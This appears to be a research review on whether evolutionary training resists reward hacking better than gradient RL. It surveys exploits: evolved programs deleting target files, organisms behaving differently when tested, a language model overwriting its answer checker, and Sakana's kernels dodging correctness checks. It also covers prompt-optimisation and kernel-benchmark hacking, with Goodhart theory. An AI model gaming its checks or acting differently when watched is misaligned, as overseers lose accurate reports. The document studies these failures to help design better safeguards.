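GenProg repairs faulty software by evolving programs and scoring each one by the number of tests it passes. MIT Lincoln Labs tried it on a program that sometimes failed to sort numbers correctly. The tests checked whether the output was in order, and GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list, which contains nothing out of order. Another project scored programs by how closely their output matched target files stored on disk. After several generations, many programs suddenly had perfect scores although they were visibly broken. One of them had deleted the target files, and the scoring function gave every program full marks when the files were missing. Similarly, the language model in *Countdown-Code* learned to overwrite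 the function that checked its answers.

Charles Ofria's experiment used digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves and compete for computing time. The experiment had no explicit fitness function, and organisms that copied themselves faster left more descendants. They could speed up their copying by performing certain tasks. Ofria wanted to study how organisms cope with harmful mutations, so he tried to block the helpful ones. Whenever a mutation occurred, he paused the system, measured the mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment, and removed the mutant if it copied faster than its parent.

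Copying rates stayed level at first and then rose. Ofria had used the same inputs in every test, and the organisms had evolved to respond to those inputs by not copying themselves. He then made the test inputs resemble those in the main environment, but the organisms evolved to perform the useful tasks only some of the time. An organism that performed them half the time had an even chance of looking slow during the test and surviving to copy itself quickly afterwards. Ofria finally stopped the rise by tracking copying rates in the main environment and removing any organism that copied itself faster than its ancestors.

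In 1997, Robert Feldt evolved software to control the braking of aircraft landing on a carrier, where a cable catches the plane and two drums apply pressure to the cable. He expected a long search, but nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once because they exploited a bug in the simulator. They applied a force so large that the number overflowed the memory set aside for it and became zero, so the simulator recorded no stress on the plane or its pilot and gave a perfect score.

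The collection includes many other exploits. These six show how widely the evolved material varied:

| What evolved | Flaw | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bodies and neural controllers of simulated walkers | Fitness was average speed over ten simulated seconds | Tall, rigid creatures that fell over |
| Bodies and neural controllers of simulated swimmers | Fast movements caused errors in the simulated physics | Creatures that twitched small body parts to gain free energy |
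| Bodies of soft robots | The simulator used coarser time steps for smaller creatures | Tiny robots that sank into the floor between steps and bounced along |
| Neural networks controlling video game robots | A bug in the game engine | Robots that wiggled up walls instead of walking around them |
| Designs for optical lenses | The specification didn't rule out impractical sizes | A system with one lens more than 20 metres thick |
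| Arrangements of carbon atoms | The energy model allowed atoms to overlap | All the atoms at a single point |

### Why the anecdotes can't settle the comparison

The stories show that evolution can find exploits that take several coordinated steps, but not how often it does. The organisers asked for surprising results and chose the best ones, so nobody knows how many ordinary runs there were for each surprising one. Gradient RL also has a long list of exploits, but comparing the lengths of the two lists would mostly measure how much work researchers have done in each field and how readily they share these stories.

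The methods also differ from the one Qiu and colleagues recommend. Most of the stories involve small networks, bodies or programs, and many of the searches copied individual winners, as a genetic algorithm does, so they are weak evidence about whether the averaging in ES would have helped. The Q\*bert case matters despite having only one successful run, because it involved an ES and a network with more than a million weights.

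An earlier project had used a non-evolutionary algorithm on the same lens design problem and identified two families of solutions as probably the best possible. The evolved design beat them by a factor of two but was useless, and it was further from what the designers wanted. This is only a loose comparison for weight evolution, because neither method was training a network.

Miikkulainen and another contributor to the collection, Babak Hodjat, later co-wrote the 2025 paper with Qiu that reported less reward hacking under ES than under gradient RL. They almost certainly knew that evolution exploits flawed scores. Their claim doesn't contradict the collection, although it is easy to misread as saying that evolution never hacks.

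An exploit and an ingenious solution can look alike without a separate check against the true objective, as Hodjat found when he evolved sets of rules to route an input signal. The winning set seemed to have too few rules to do the job, so he suspected a bug and tested it on every possible input. It was right every time because it relied on the order in which the system evaluated its rules.

### Evolving a model's prompt

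Some recent evolutionary searches change a language model's instructions instead of its weights. In *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, Biddulph and Carroll (2026) tested one such method, GEPA (Genetic-Pareto), on three tasks with deliberately flawed rewards. They also trained the same model on the same tasks with gradient RL.

GEPA keeps a pool of system prompts, the standing instructions that a model reads before each request. It repeats four steps:

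1. It picks a prompt from the pool, favouring those that score best on the largest number of individual tasks.
2. The model being tested answers ten training tasks using that prompt.
3. A second language model reads the prompt, the answers and their rewards, and writes a revised prompt.
4. If the revision earns a higher average reward on the same ten tasks, it joins the pool.

At the end, GEPA returns the prompt with the highest average reward on a separate set of tasks. It resembles a genetic algorithm, except that a language model writes each variation based on what earned reward.

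The first task used multiple-choice questions from MMLU. Half of them came with a hint pointing to a wrong answer, such as a black square beside one of the options, and the model earned reward on those questions for choosing the hinted answer. In the second, users asked about delusional ideas, such as whether new streetlights were watching them. The model earned reward for agreeing with users whose past conversations showed that they trusted AI, and for replying sensibly to those who were sceptical. In the third, the model had to write a chain of words in which each neighbouring pair belongs to a common phrase, then critique the chain. The language model that graded the chain also read the critique, so admitting a weakness could lower the model's score.

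The prompts with the highest rewards produced hacking nearly every time it was possible:

| Task | Hacking rate | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions with misleading hints (best prompt for each of six hint types) | 94–100% | 0.86–0.90 | 0.38–0.40 |
| Delusional ideas | 92% | 0.83 | 0.46 |
| Word chains | 92% | 0.63 | 0.24 |

With the black-square hint, the best prompt made the model choose the marked option every time, which earned full proxy reward on half of the questions. The model's overall proxy reward was 0.89, which implies that it answered about 78% of the other questions correctly. Its true reward was 0.39. A model that ignored the hints and answered 78% of all questions correctly would have earned a true reward of 0.78 and a proxy reward of 0.39.

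These figures are for the most successful prompts, all from runs in which Biddulph and Carroll told the second model to look for reward-hacking strategies. In some of those runs it also saw answers from a model trained with gradient RL. The average was much lower, with optimised prompts producing hacking 47% of the time (standard error ten percentage points) in the word-chain runs used to test ways of removing hacks.

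Without the instruction to look for hacks, GEPA still found the hints readily, but only one of nine runs on delusional ideas and one of nine on word chains reached a hacking rate above 60%. Biddulph and Carroll noticed that the models writing the prompts seemed to avoid suggesting hacks, which they attribute to alignment training. If they are right, the low rates don't carry over to neuroevolution that adds Gaussian noise to a network's weights, because no language model proposes the changes.

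Gradient RL usually earned more proxy reward than GEPA, and on two of the three tasks, no evolved prompt fully matched it. Gradient RL also hacked readily. On the task with delusional ideas, all 21 versions of the model saved during RL training had hacking rates of at least 20%.

This doesn't show that evolution is safer at an equal score. The RL runs used 20 to 160 times as many model answers and had no KL penalty to keep the model close to its original behavior, so they had more opportunity to raise the proxy score. When the researchers showed GEPA the RL-trained model's answers on word chains, its final reward rose by about 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1. This suggests GEPA had scored lower on that task at least partly because it hadn't found strategies that would have worked.

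The evolved prompts did have one clear advantage in that people could read them. The best word-chain prompt, for example, told the model to call every connection valid and never express doubt. Among word-chain prompts that caused frequent hacking, an AI monitor found the strategy stated in the prompt 93% of the time when GEPA had been told to look for hacks, and 32% of the time in the one run that found the hack without being told. When the monitor read the reasoning of RL-trained models that hacked as often, it found the strategy only 1% of the time. Deleting the offending instructions also cut the average hacking rate on this task from 47% to 25%. A network with evolved weights would lack this advantage because its weights, unlike a plain-language prompt, would be as hard to read as those trained by backpropagation.

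### Evolving code

Sakana AI, a Japanese company, used evolution to speed up kernels, the small programs that carry out a neural network's calculations on a graphics processor. *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which language models translate an operation from PyTorch, a standard software library, into CUDA, the programming platform for Nvidia's processors. The system then shows the models up to five earlier kernels that passed a correctness test, ordered from slowest to fastest, and asks for better ones. It tests the new kernels, times the correct ones and adds them to the stock of examples. A kernel's fitness score is its speed, provided that its output matches PyTorch's.

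The system worked through KernelBench, a set of 250 such tasks. For 186 of them it produced a kernel at least as fast as PyTorch's own, with a median speedup of 1.52 times, and for a few the reported speedup was 50 times or more. According to the newsletter Import AI (2025), a Twitter user who examined some of the kernels found that they had cheated the evaluation. In a later statement, reproduced in the article *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, Sakana acknowledged that its system had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code and used it to avoid the correctness check in a number of cases. The company apologised and said the system could also find other exploits in the benchmark's tasks.

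The company's researchers later measured how much the exploits had affected the results. In *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025) ran a revised version of the system on 200 KernelBench tasks and got an average speedup of 3.13 times. When they excluded the tasks with exploitable flaws, the average fell to 1.49 times. Some kernels had achieved false speedups of 50 to 120 times, and seven false speedups of 50 times among the 200 tasks would be enough to account for the whole difference.

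Some exploits are almost ordinary programming. A kernel might skip an operation that didn't affect the test output, or rely on a pattern in the test inputs that wouldn't hold elsewhere. The researchers built a stricter benchmark that varies the inputs and times each kernel in several ways. Even then, kernels evolved for two of the simpler operations lost speed on input sizes that weren't used in the search.

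Gradient RL also found exploits in KernelBench. In *CUDA-L1* (2025), a model trained with reinforcement learning wrote kernels that created extra CUDA streams, which are separate queues of work for the processor. The benchmark's timer didn't measure these streams properly, so it showed an 18-fold speedup when the calculation was no faster. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026) reports that AI agents optimising kernels have also hidden work on extra streams, and have stored results to reuse when the timing loop repeats the same calculation.

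*Kevin* (2025), another project that used gradient RL, describes a bug that would let a kernel pass without doing all of its work. KernelBench ran PyTorch's correct version first and then the kernel under test, which could receive the same memory for its output with the correct answer still in it. A kernel that calculated only part of the result would leave the rest of the old answer in place and pass the check. The developers fixed this by running the kernel under test first.

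That repair makes it harder to compare evolution directly with gradient RL. Lange, Sun and colleagues found that their evolutionary system beat Kevin's reported results on the same 200 tasks by a wide margin, then traced much of their system's speedup to exploits. Kevin's developers had removed some of the loopholes before training, so Kevin's lower scores may partly reflect a better reward. The two systems also used different language models. Gradient training had already shaped the models that wrote the evolutionary system's kernels, so this search doesn't isolate the effect of evolution the way randomly changing a network's weights would.

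## What happens when the fitness score is a flawed proxy?

If an exploit earns the highest possible score, any optimiser that fully maximises the proxy will end up with that exploit, whether it evolves the weights or follows a gradient. Optimisers can still differ in which exploits they reach before training stops and how long they take to reach them. To tell whether one method resists hacking better than another, researchers need to compare the true quality of the trained networks at the same proxy score, because a method that hacks less may only have optimised the proxy less.

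### One optimum for every optimiser

The score and the set of possible policies determine which policy ranks highest. The training algorithm affects only how training searches for it. In the Lego example, always flipping the block earns the maximum reward, so that policy is optimal whether training uses an evolution strategy, a genetic algorithm or gradient RL. Laidlaw and colleagues likewise look at a proxy's optimal policies to judge whether it is hackable, regardless of which algorithm finds them.

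An exploit can also earn the same score as honest work. Wang and colleagues describe a proxy as a compression of the true objective that gives many different behaviours the same score. For example, a valid proof and a fabricated argument might both earn full marks. An optimiser can then reach the maximum without cheating, and which behaviour it finds depends on where it starts and how it searches. The conciseness experiment was such a case, because a nonsense symbol could at best match the right answer's score. The choice of algorithm can matter more when the scores tie than when cheating scores higher.

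All this assumes that the methods maximise the same quantity. ES maximises a smoothed score, which can lower the value of a narrow exploit. A KL penalty also changes the target. Under a penalty of weight $\beta$, the best policy multiplies each output's original probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the reward, and rescales the results to sum to 1 (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024, *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*).

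Suppose an exploit has an original probability of 1 in 1,000 and a reward of 1, while every other output earns 0.5. With a penalty coefficient of $\beta = 1$, the best policy uses the exploit 0.16% of the time. This rises to 13% with $\beta = 0.1$ and 99.6% with $\beta = 0.04$, the value Shao and colleagues used for GRPO. A strong enough penalty keeps this exploit rare even if the optimiser is perfect, but it also limits honest improvement. An experiment that gives GRPO a penalty and ES none compares different objectives as well as different algorithms.

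### Picking the best of 30

When networks are selected by an imperfect score, the winner's score tends to overstate its quality, even if there is no exploit to find. Suppose each network's fitness is its true quality plus an independent error, both normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The fitness scores then have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41. The highest of 30 independent scores is on average about 2.04 standard deviations above the mean, or $1.41 \times 2.04 \approx 2.9$. Because quality and error vary equally, each makes up half of the winner's score on average, so the winner's true quality averages only about 1.4.

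Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule. If quality $X$ and error $Z$ are independent and normal with mean 0, a network with proxy score $\hat{x}$ has an expected quality of

$$\hat{x}\,\frac{\text{Var}(X)}{\text{Var}(X)+\text{Var}(Z)}$$

If the error had a standard deviation of 3, only a tenth of the score would reflect true quality, on average. The highest-scoring of 30 candidates would score about 6.5 and have a true quality of about 0.65. In this model, more selection still raises true quality, but by less than it raises the score.

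That changes if the error is *heavy-tailed*, meaning that extreme values are far more common than under a normal distribution. One example is the Cauchy distribution, whose tails are so thick that it has no finite mean. The table compares normal and Cauchy errors, with true quality still standard normal. For Cauchy errors, it gives the median winning score instead of the mean.

| Selection | Normal error: score | Normal error: true quality | Cauchy error: score | Cauchy error: true quality |
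|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 30 | 2.9 | 1.4 | 14 | 0.2 |
| Best of 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 460 | Below 0.01 |

With Cauchy errors, stronger selection produces a very high score but a network no better than average. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that this happens whenever the error is independent of quality and has sufficiently heavier tails. An extreme score is then almost always due to an extreme error, so it is no evidence of high quality. If the error is independent and its tails are light enough, they prove that true quality instead rises without limit as selection gets stricter, provided that quality has no upper bound. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) likewise finds only a weak effect for normal errors, but shows that power-law errors can make the proxy and the goal negatively correlated.

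Kwa and colleagues also show that a KL penalty can fail when the reward's errors are heavy-tailed. A policy can greatly raise its average reward, while barely changing its behaviour, by very rarely producing an output whose reward is far too high. Keeping KL divergence low therefore doesn't guarantee protection against a flawed reward, in evolution or in gradient RL.

They also found that the scores from two language reward models were mostly consistent with light tails. An automated search for token sequences that the larger model overrated reached a score of only 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for ordinary text. Rewards from games and simulators may not have light tails, since a single bug in Q\*bert was worth nearly a million points.

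Real errors are rarely independent of quality, as Kwa and colleagues acknowledge. An exploit often scores highly by skipping the task, so a large error comes with low quality. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops the independence assumption and finds that the dependence between error and quality matters as well as the tails. In one case, large errors tend to occur with small values of the goal, and optimisation drives the goal towards zero while the error grows without limit.

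### Waiting for a rare exploit

Suppose that 1 in 1,000 random variants of a network performs an exploit, and that the exploit beats every honest score. A generation of 30 contains at least one such variant with probability

$$1 - 0.999^{30} \approx 3\%$$

Over 200 generations the search tries 6,000 variants. If each variant independently has a 0.1% chance of containing the exploit, the chance of finding it at least once is $1 - 0.999^{6000}$, or about 99.8%. A short trial run can easily miss the exploit, because 55% of runs would not produce it in their first 20 generations. An exploit that arises in 1 of a million variants would turn up in only about 0.6% of full runs.

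In practice, the draws are not independent across generations, because each generation builds on the last. Selection moves the search towards the exploit if partial versions of it also score well, so the exploit appears sooner, but moves the search away if every route to the exploit passes through networks that score badly.

Evolution varies the weights and gradient RL varies the actions, so each method can find exploits that the other misses. For example, an exploit might have a 1 in 1,000 chance of appearing under weight noise but a 1 in a million chance under token sampling, or the reverse.

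Once one network has the exploit, a genetic algorithm can spread it faster than ES would. If the algorithm chooses 20 parents from 1,000 networks, the network with the exploit produces about 50 of the next 1,000 offspring. If half of those still perform the exploit, these roughly 25 networks fill all 20 parent places. One generation later, about half the population performs it.

### Overoptimisation under selection and gradient RL

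In 2022, Gao and colleagues measured how true quality changes with more optimisation against a flawed reward. They compared PPO with *best-of-n* sampling, in which a model writes $n$ answers to a prompt and the program returns the one a reward model scores highest. Best-of-n shows what selection does without any change to the weights, though they didn't test evolution.

A reward model with 6 billion weights stood in for the true objective, because collecting human judgements at every stage would have cost too much. Its labels on pairs of answers were used to train the proxies, which were smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion weights. The policies were GPT-3 models, and most of the PPO runs had no KL penalty.

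Under both methods, the true score rose at first and then fell while the proxy score kept rising. Writing $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, they found that these formulas fitted the true score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-n}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the early gain and $\beta$ sets the later damage, with separate values for each method and proxy. This $\beta$ is not the weight of a KL penalty. The best-of-n curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. Larger proxies had smaller values of $\beta$. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it then correctly predicted the results up to $n = 60{,}000$.

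Gao and colleagues attribute the decline in these curves mainly to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. For instance, a reward model may have learned that longer answers are better, and keep rewarding length after extra length stops helping. Independent normal error can't explain the decline, because under that assumption true quality never falls.

PPO needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n to produce the same improvement or the same damage. Gao and colleagues therefore advise against using KL to compare how much different methods have optimised. When they plotted the true score against the proxy score instead, the two methods looked much more alike. PPO had a larger gap between the proxy and true scores early on, but its true score later reached a higher peak.

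Later work found similar patterns with newer models. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the RL formula to methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) reports that, at large $n$, best-of-n kept raising the proxy reward while accuracy fell on mathematics and general-knowledge questions.

The amount of data behind the proxy also limits the gain. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, with a reward model of 70 billion weights as the true objective. In their theory, the best achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

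$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ the KL divergence that the policy may use. Once $K$ passes about $\log M$, further optimisation has nothing reliable left to work with and risks lowering the true score. In the experiments, the peak true score closely followed $\sqrt{\log M}$, which rises by only 40% when the number of comparisons grows 500-fold.

Aouad and colleagues found the same pattern when they replaced best-of-n with an idealised form of KL-penalised RL, which reweights a fixed pool of answers without training a network. They compare reward optimisation to choosing among independent normal draws using noisy comparisons, which is close to the best-of-30 example. Their results suggest that the quality of the score limits real improvement with either optimiser, but they haven't tested this on evolved weights.

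### Why repeated selection has no ceiling

A single round of best-of-n can change a model's behaviour only so much. Rank all possible answers by proxy score, and let $u$ be the fraction that score below a given answer. For one random answer, $u$ is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of $n$, its density is $n u^{n-1}$. The KL divergence between these two distributions is

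$$\int_0^1 n u^{n-1}\,\log\!\left(n u^{n-1}\right) du \;=\; \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

which is 2.43 for $n = 30$. Gao and colleagues, like many others, treated this as the exact divergence of best-of-n. Beirami and colleagues prove that it is an upper bound. The calculation assumes that the model never gives the same answer twice, and repeated answers reduce the true value. If a model can give only two answers, each with probability one half, best-of-n can do no more than make the better one certain. The divergence then stays below $\log 2$, about 0.69, however large $n$ is.

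Best-of-$n$ also can't make any answer more than $n$ times as likely as it is in a single sample. If the model gives an exploit with probability 1 in 1,000, best-of-30 returns it at most 3% of the time.

Evolution selects repeatedly, and each round starts from the result of the last. In an ideal case where offspring behave exactly as the previous winners did, picking the best of 30 each round raises the exploit's frequency from 0.1% to 3% after one round, 59% after two, and practically 100% after three. Two rounds are equivalent to picking the best of 900, and three to picking the best of 27,000. After $k$ rounds the bound is about $3.4k - 1$, or 679 after 200 rounds, which rules out almost nothing.

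Real evolution amplifies an exploit more slowly than perfect copying would, because offspring are imperfect copies. But mutation can also create behaviour that the original model would almost never show, which best-of-n can't do.

Even after one round of selection on weights, the trained network's outputs may differ greatly from the original model's despite the bound. If a program picks the best of 30 perturbed networks, the bound limits only how far its choice departs from a random choice among such networks. Wahi (2026) similarly notes in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that when methods are combined, the best-of-n bound holds only relative to the model that supplied the candidates, and one can't simply add the KL divergences of successive steps.

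Qiu and colleagues' ES also starts each round from the weights the last round produced, and Abdi and colleagues found that those weights kept moving away from the original model. A population of 30 limits what ES can do in one round, but it doesn't limit how far the model can change over the whole run.

### When is a proxy impossible to hack?

Skalse and colleagues call a proxy unhackable if it and the true reward never rank two policies in opposite orders. They illustrate this with a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. If the proxy rewards only the attic, the robot scores higher for cleaning the attic than for cleaning the other two rooms, though the owner would prefer the other two clean. If the proxy rewards the attic and the bedroom, no such reversal occurs as long as the robot always cleans the same rooms.

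This second proxy fails when a robot can act randomly. A robot that cleans the attic on half of all days and otherwise does nothing earns an average of 0.5 from the proxy. A robot that cleans only the kitchen every day earns 0, although it does twice as much useful work.

The general proof uses the same idea. Suppose a proxy and a true reward, neither of them constant, never rank two policies in opposite orders. One policy is then best on both measures and another is worst on both. We can mix these two policies by flipping a biased coin before each run to choose which one to follow. As the coin's bias changes, the mixture's average reward moves smoothly from worst to best on both measures. For any third policy, the mixture therefore matches its proxy reward at one bias and its true reward at one bias. If these two biases differed, a mixture with a bias between them would score higher than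 the third policy on one measure and lower on the other, which contradicts the assumption. So the two biases must be equal for every policy, and the proxy must rank all policies exactly as the true reward does.

This version of the proof needs policies that can remember the coin toss, but Skalse and colleagues reach the same conclusion for policies without memory. The conclusion also holds for only the policies that score close to the proxy's maximum, or only those that are almost deterministic, so optimising the proxy very successfully doesn't avoid the problem.

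The result is weaker for a finite set of policies, such as those that always choose the same action in the same situation. In that case, every true reward has at least one unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward. This arguably applies to the language models in the ES experiments, which always picked the most probable token. But the theorem only guarantees that such a proxy exists, and developers have no reason to assume that their own proxy is unhackable.

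Skalse and colleagues suggest that future work should weight each reversal by how likely training is to encounter it. Any advantage of evolution over gradient RL would have to come from a lower probability of encountering these reversals.

### Does staying close to the original model help?

Qiu and colleagues regard the low KL divergence of their ES models as a favourable sign, and staying close does limit the possible damage. If the proxy's error varies over a range of width $M$, Wahi shows that moving a KL divergence of $D$ from the original model can increase the average overestimate by at most

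$$M\sqrt{D/2}$$

However, a lower limit for one method doesn't mean that it exploits the proxy less. Wahi gives a counterexample with three possible outputs, all worthless. The proxy mistakenly gives the second output a reward of 1. The original model produces each output a third of the time, so the proxy initially overestimates the model's average reward by 1/3.

| Policy | Probabilities of the three outputs | KL divergence | Overestimate |
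|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Policy A | 0.70, 0.15, 0.15 | 0.280 | 0.15 |
| Policy B | 0.33, 0.40, 0.27 | 0.013 | 0.40 |

Policy B moves slightly towards the proxy's mistake. Policy A moves more than 20 times as far in KL divergence, but away from the mistake.

Which outputs the proxy overrates can also reverse the ranking of methods. In another of Wahi's calculations, with five possible outputs, the original model earns a true reward of 0.31. When the proxy overrates two rare, poor outputs, best-of-$n$ first raises the true reward to about 0.68, then lowers it towards 0.10 as $n$ grows. A more restricted method, a rough stand-in for prompt optimisation, ends at 0.60 because it can't concentrate on the rare outputs. When the proxy instead overrates the most common output, the restricted method can exploit the error too, and its true reward falls to 0.04 while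 its proxy reward is 0.87.

Wahi proves that if one method can reach every policy that another can, the first method's worst possible overestimate is at least as large as the second's. This doesn't rank ES against GRPO when both can change every weight of the same model, because in principle each can reach any network that the other can. In practice, the difference comes from which of those networks each search reaches. Hoy and colleagues measured an 87-fold difference in weight movement, but this is even less informative about hacking than KL, because most of that movement hardly changes the model's outputs.

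### Is a weaker optimiser safer?

Once further optimisation of the proxy starts to lower the true score, a weaker optimiser does less harm because it stops before it reaches the worst exploits. That could be a reason to prefer evolution, which optimises less effectively, but a developer could get the same benefit by stopping a stronger optimiser earlier. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a KL penalty had the same effect on the true score as early stopping. A weak optimiser also becomes stronger if the developer gives it a larger population or more rounds.

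The normal-error example shows that comparing optimisers by the gap between proxy score and true quality can mislead. If a weak optimiser picks the best of 3 networks, its winner scores about 1.2 on the proxy and has a true quality of about 0.6. If a strong optimiser picks the best of 1,000, its winner scores about 4.6 and has a true quality of about 2.3. The strong optimiser produces the better network, and half of the score reflects true quality in both cases. But the weak optimiser looks almost four times as safe, because its gap is 0.6 rather than 2.3.

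A fair test compares true quality at equal proxy scores. Researchers would start both methods from the same model, record the proxy score and an independent measure of the true objective throughout training, and plot the true measure against the proxy score, including the runs that hacked. If the two curves coincide, the methods differ only in how quickly they raise the proxy score. If the curve for evolution is higher, evolution produces better true quality at the same proxy score. The curves may also cross, as they did for PPO and best-of-n, in which case the better method depends on where training stops.

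The test can't distinguish between methods at scores that honest work can't reach. Suppose the best honest policy scores 0.8 and the exploit scores 1. Any policy that mixes honest work with the exploit and averages 0.9 must use the exploit at least half the time, whichever algorithm produced it. It is more useful to compare methods at scores below 0.8, where one might reach a given score honestly and another by cheating.

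*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which proxy scores are nearly equal but true quality differs greatly, although its searches evolve programs and don't change the weights. AI agents had to build 30 pieces of software, such as a database or an operating system kernel. They could see tests of individual features, while hidden tests checked whether the features worked together as the specification required. Nearly all the agents scored almost perfectly on the visible tests, but their scores on the hidden tests varied widely.

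The search strategy mattered, but none was consistently best. AIDE repeatedly branches from the highest-scoring program so far, while Autoresearch refines a single line of programs and keeps the best one. With OpenAI's agent Codex, AIDE did best on the hidden tests and Autoresearch had the largest gap between visible and hidden scores. With the open-source agent OpenCode, AIDE had the largest gap. Anthropic's Claude Code had gaps of 43 to 48 percentage points under all three strategies tested.

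Zhao and colleagues count the whole gap between visible and hidden test scores as reward hacking, though some of it may reflect ordinary mistakes in difficult software. Their results also give little support to the idea that weaker models are less prone to reward hacking. Less capable models reached about the same visible scores as stronger ones but did worse on the hidden tests, and longer searches didn't reliably close the gap.

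## Which design choices make an evolutionary run easier or harder to exploit?

A genetic algorithm with elitism is the easiest to exploit, because it copies the winning network unchanged, including any exploit it has found. An evolution strategy discards that network after moving its current parameters only part of the way towards it. How far they move depends on how the strategy converts scores into update weights. Ranking the scores, rewarding novelty and varying the test conditions can each stop some exploits, but none of them stops an exploit that works under every condition and scores higher than doing the task as intended. The broadest safeguards change how developers measure fitness, and gradient RL can use nearly all of those too.

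### What one update does with an exploiter

Suppose 30 networks compete in one round. Twenty-nine do the task as intended and score between 0.5 and 1, while one happens to perform an exploit that scores 100.

A genetic algorithm that keeps the five best networks as parents carries the exploiter into the next generation unchanged. It fills the other 29 places with mutated copies of randomly chosen parents, so about six of them descend from the exploiter. The exploit stays in the population until another network outscores the exploiter or the exploiter fails a later test. The size of the score doesn't matter, since an exploiter scoring 1.01 would leave just as many offspring.

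In ES, the exploiter's influence depends on the weight its perturbation gets in the average. With raw scores, that weight is the score itself, so the exploiter has at least 100 times the influence of any network that doesn't exploit the reward. *Efficient Natural Evolution Strategies* (2012) warns that extreme scores distort the gradient this way and can make a search converge too early or become numerically unstable.

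Qiu and colleagues standardise the scores first, which puts a ceiling on the exploiter's weight. Treat the honest scores as 0 and the exploit's score as $S$. The mean is $S/30$ and the standard deviation is $S\sqrt{29}/30$, so the exploiter's standardised score, or z-score, is

$$\frac{S - S/30}{S\sqrt{29}/30} = \sqrt{29} \approx 5.4$$

$S$ cancels, so a larger score can't raise the weight any further.

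Ranking the networks lowers the maximum weight that any one of them can get. *Natural Evolution Strategies* (2011) replaces the scores with weights that depend only on their order. *Bridging Spherical Black-Box Optimizers* (2026) gives a simple version, in which the network with rank $r$ gets a weight of $r/N - 0.5$, and the best of $N$ networks has rank $N$. When these weights are rescaled to have the same spread as z-scores, the best of 30 networks gets about 1.7. *Non-Differentiable Supervised Learning with Evolution Strategies and Hybrid Methods* (2019) uses a logarithmic formula that gives more weight to the top ranks and the same weight to the whole bottom half. On the same scale, the best of 30 gets about 3.3.

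The table shows how far the centre moves towards the exploiter, as a fraction of the distance between them, using Qiu and colleagues' step size of half σ.

| Weighting rule | Exploiter's weight | Move if the exploit scores 100 | Move if it scores a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | The score itself | 167% | About 1.7 million % |
| Z-scores | 5.4 | 9% | 9% |
| Logarithmic ranks | 3.3 | 5.5% | 5.5% |
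| Linear ranks | 1.7 | 2.8% | 2.8% |

The exploiter also shrinks the difference between the z-scores of the best and worst honest networks from more than 3 to about 0.03, so the round contributes almost nothing to learning the real task. Rank weighting preserves nearly all of the difference between the honest networks. Qiu and colleagues left it out to keep their algorithm simple, so the ES they tested for reward hacking was more sensitive to outliers than it needed to be.

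Moving 9% of the way toward the exploiter barely brings the next round's copies closer to it. In a large network, two random perturbations are almost at right angles, so a new copy is typically 1.41 perturbation lengths from the exploiter before the update and 1.35 after it. A GA's offspring, by contrast, start from the exploiter itself. ES will therefore usually lose an exploit that works only with nearly exact weights, though it can still strengthen one that requires only a push in a single direction.

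Ranking the scores protects against an exploit only while few copies perform it. Once half of the 30 copies do, their average weight is 1 under z-scores and 0.87 under linear ranks, so both rules move the centre towards the exploit at a similar rate. The ES that exploited Q\*bert also ranked its scores.

### Noise scale and population size

A larger noise scale (σ) makes ES less sensitive to narrow exploits, but also to legitimate solutions that need equally precise weights. According to Ba and colleagues, if σ is too small, the search covers a narrow neighbourhood and may overfit the observed rewards. If it is too large, training can become unstable and performance can collapse. Developers can't set σ by the width of an exploit they haven't seen, so in practice they choose it for performance on the proxy.

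A larger population includes a rare exploit more often but moves less towards it each time. Suppose again that one copy in 1,000 performs an exploit, and that it earns a very high score. A population of 30 includes an exploiter in about 3% of rounds and, under z-scores, its centre moves 9% of the way towards the exploiter each time. A population of 1,000 includes at least one in about 63% of rounds, but a lone exploiter then moves the centre only 1.6% of the way. Its score still squeezes the honest scores together in most rounds. With linear ranks, the larger population's centre would move less than 0.1% of the way, and the differences between honest scores would still guide the update. A large population therefore protects much better against exploits when the algorithm also ranks the scores.

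Small populations have a different problem when the reward is binary, as it is when a program marks each answer right or wrong. Cho and Han (2026), in *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning*, studied ES with mirrored pairs of perturbed copies. If both copies answer the same number of questions correctly, the pair gives no information about which way to move. They estimate the probability of such a tie as

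$$q \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{4\pi B\,p(1-p)(1-\rho)}}$$

where $B$ is the number of questions in the batch, $p$ the model's accuracy and $\rho$ the correlation between the two copies' correct answers. Small batches, very high or low accuracy, and copies that succeed on the same questions all make ties more likely.

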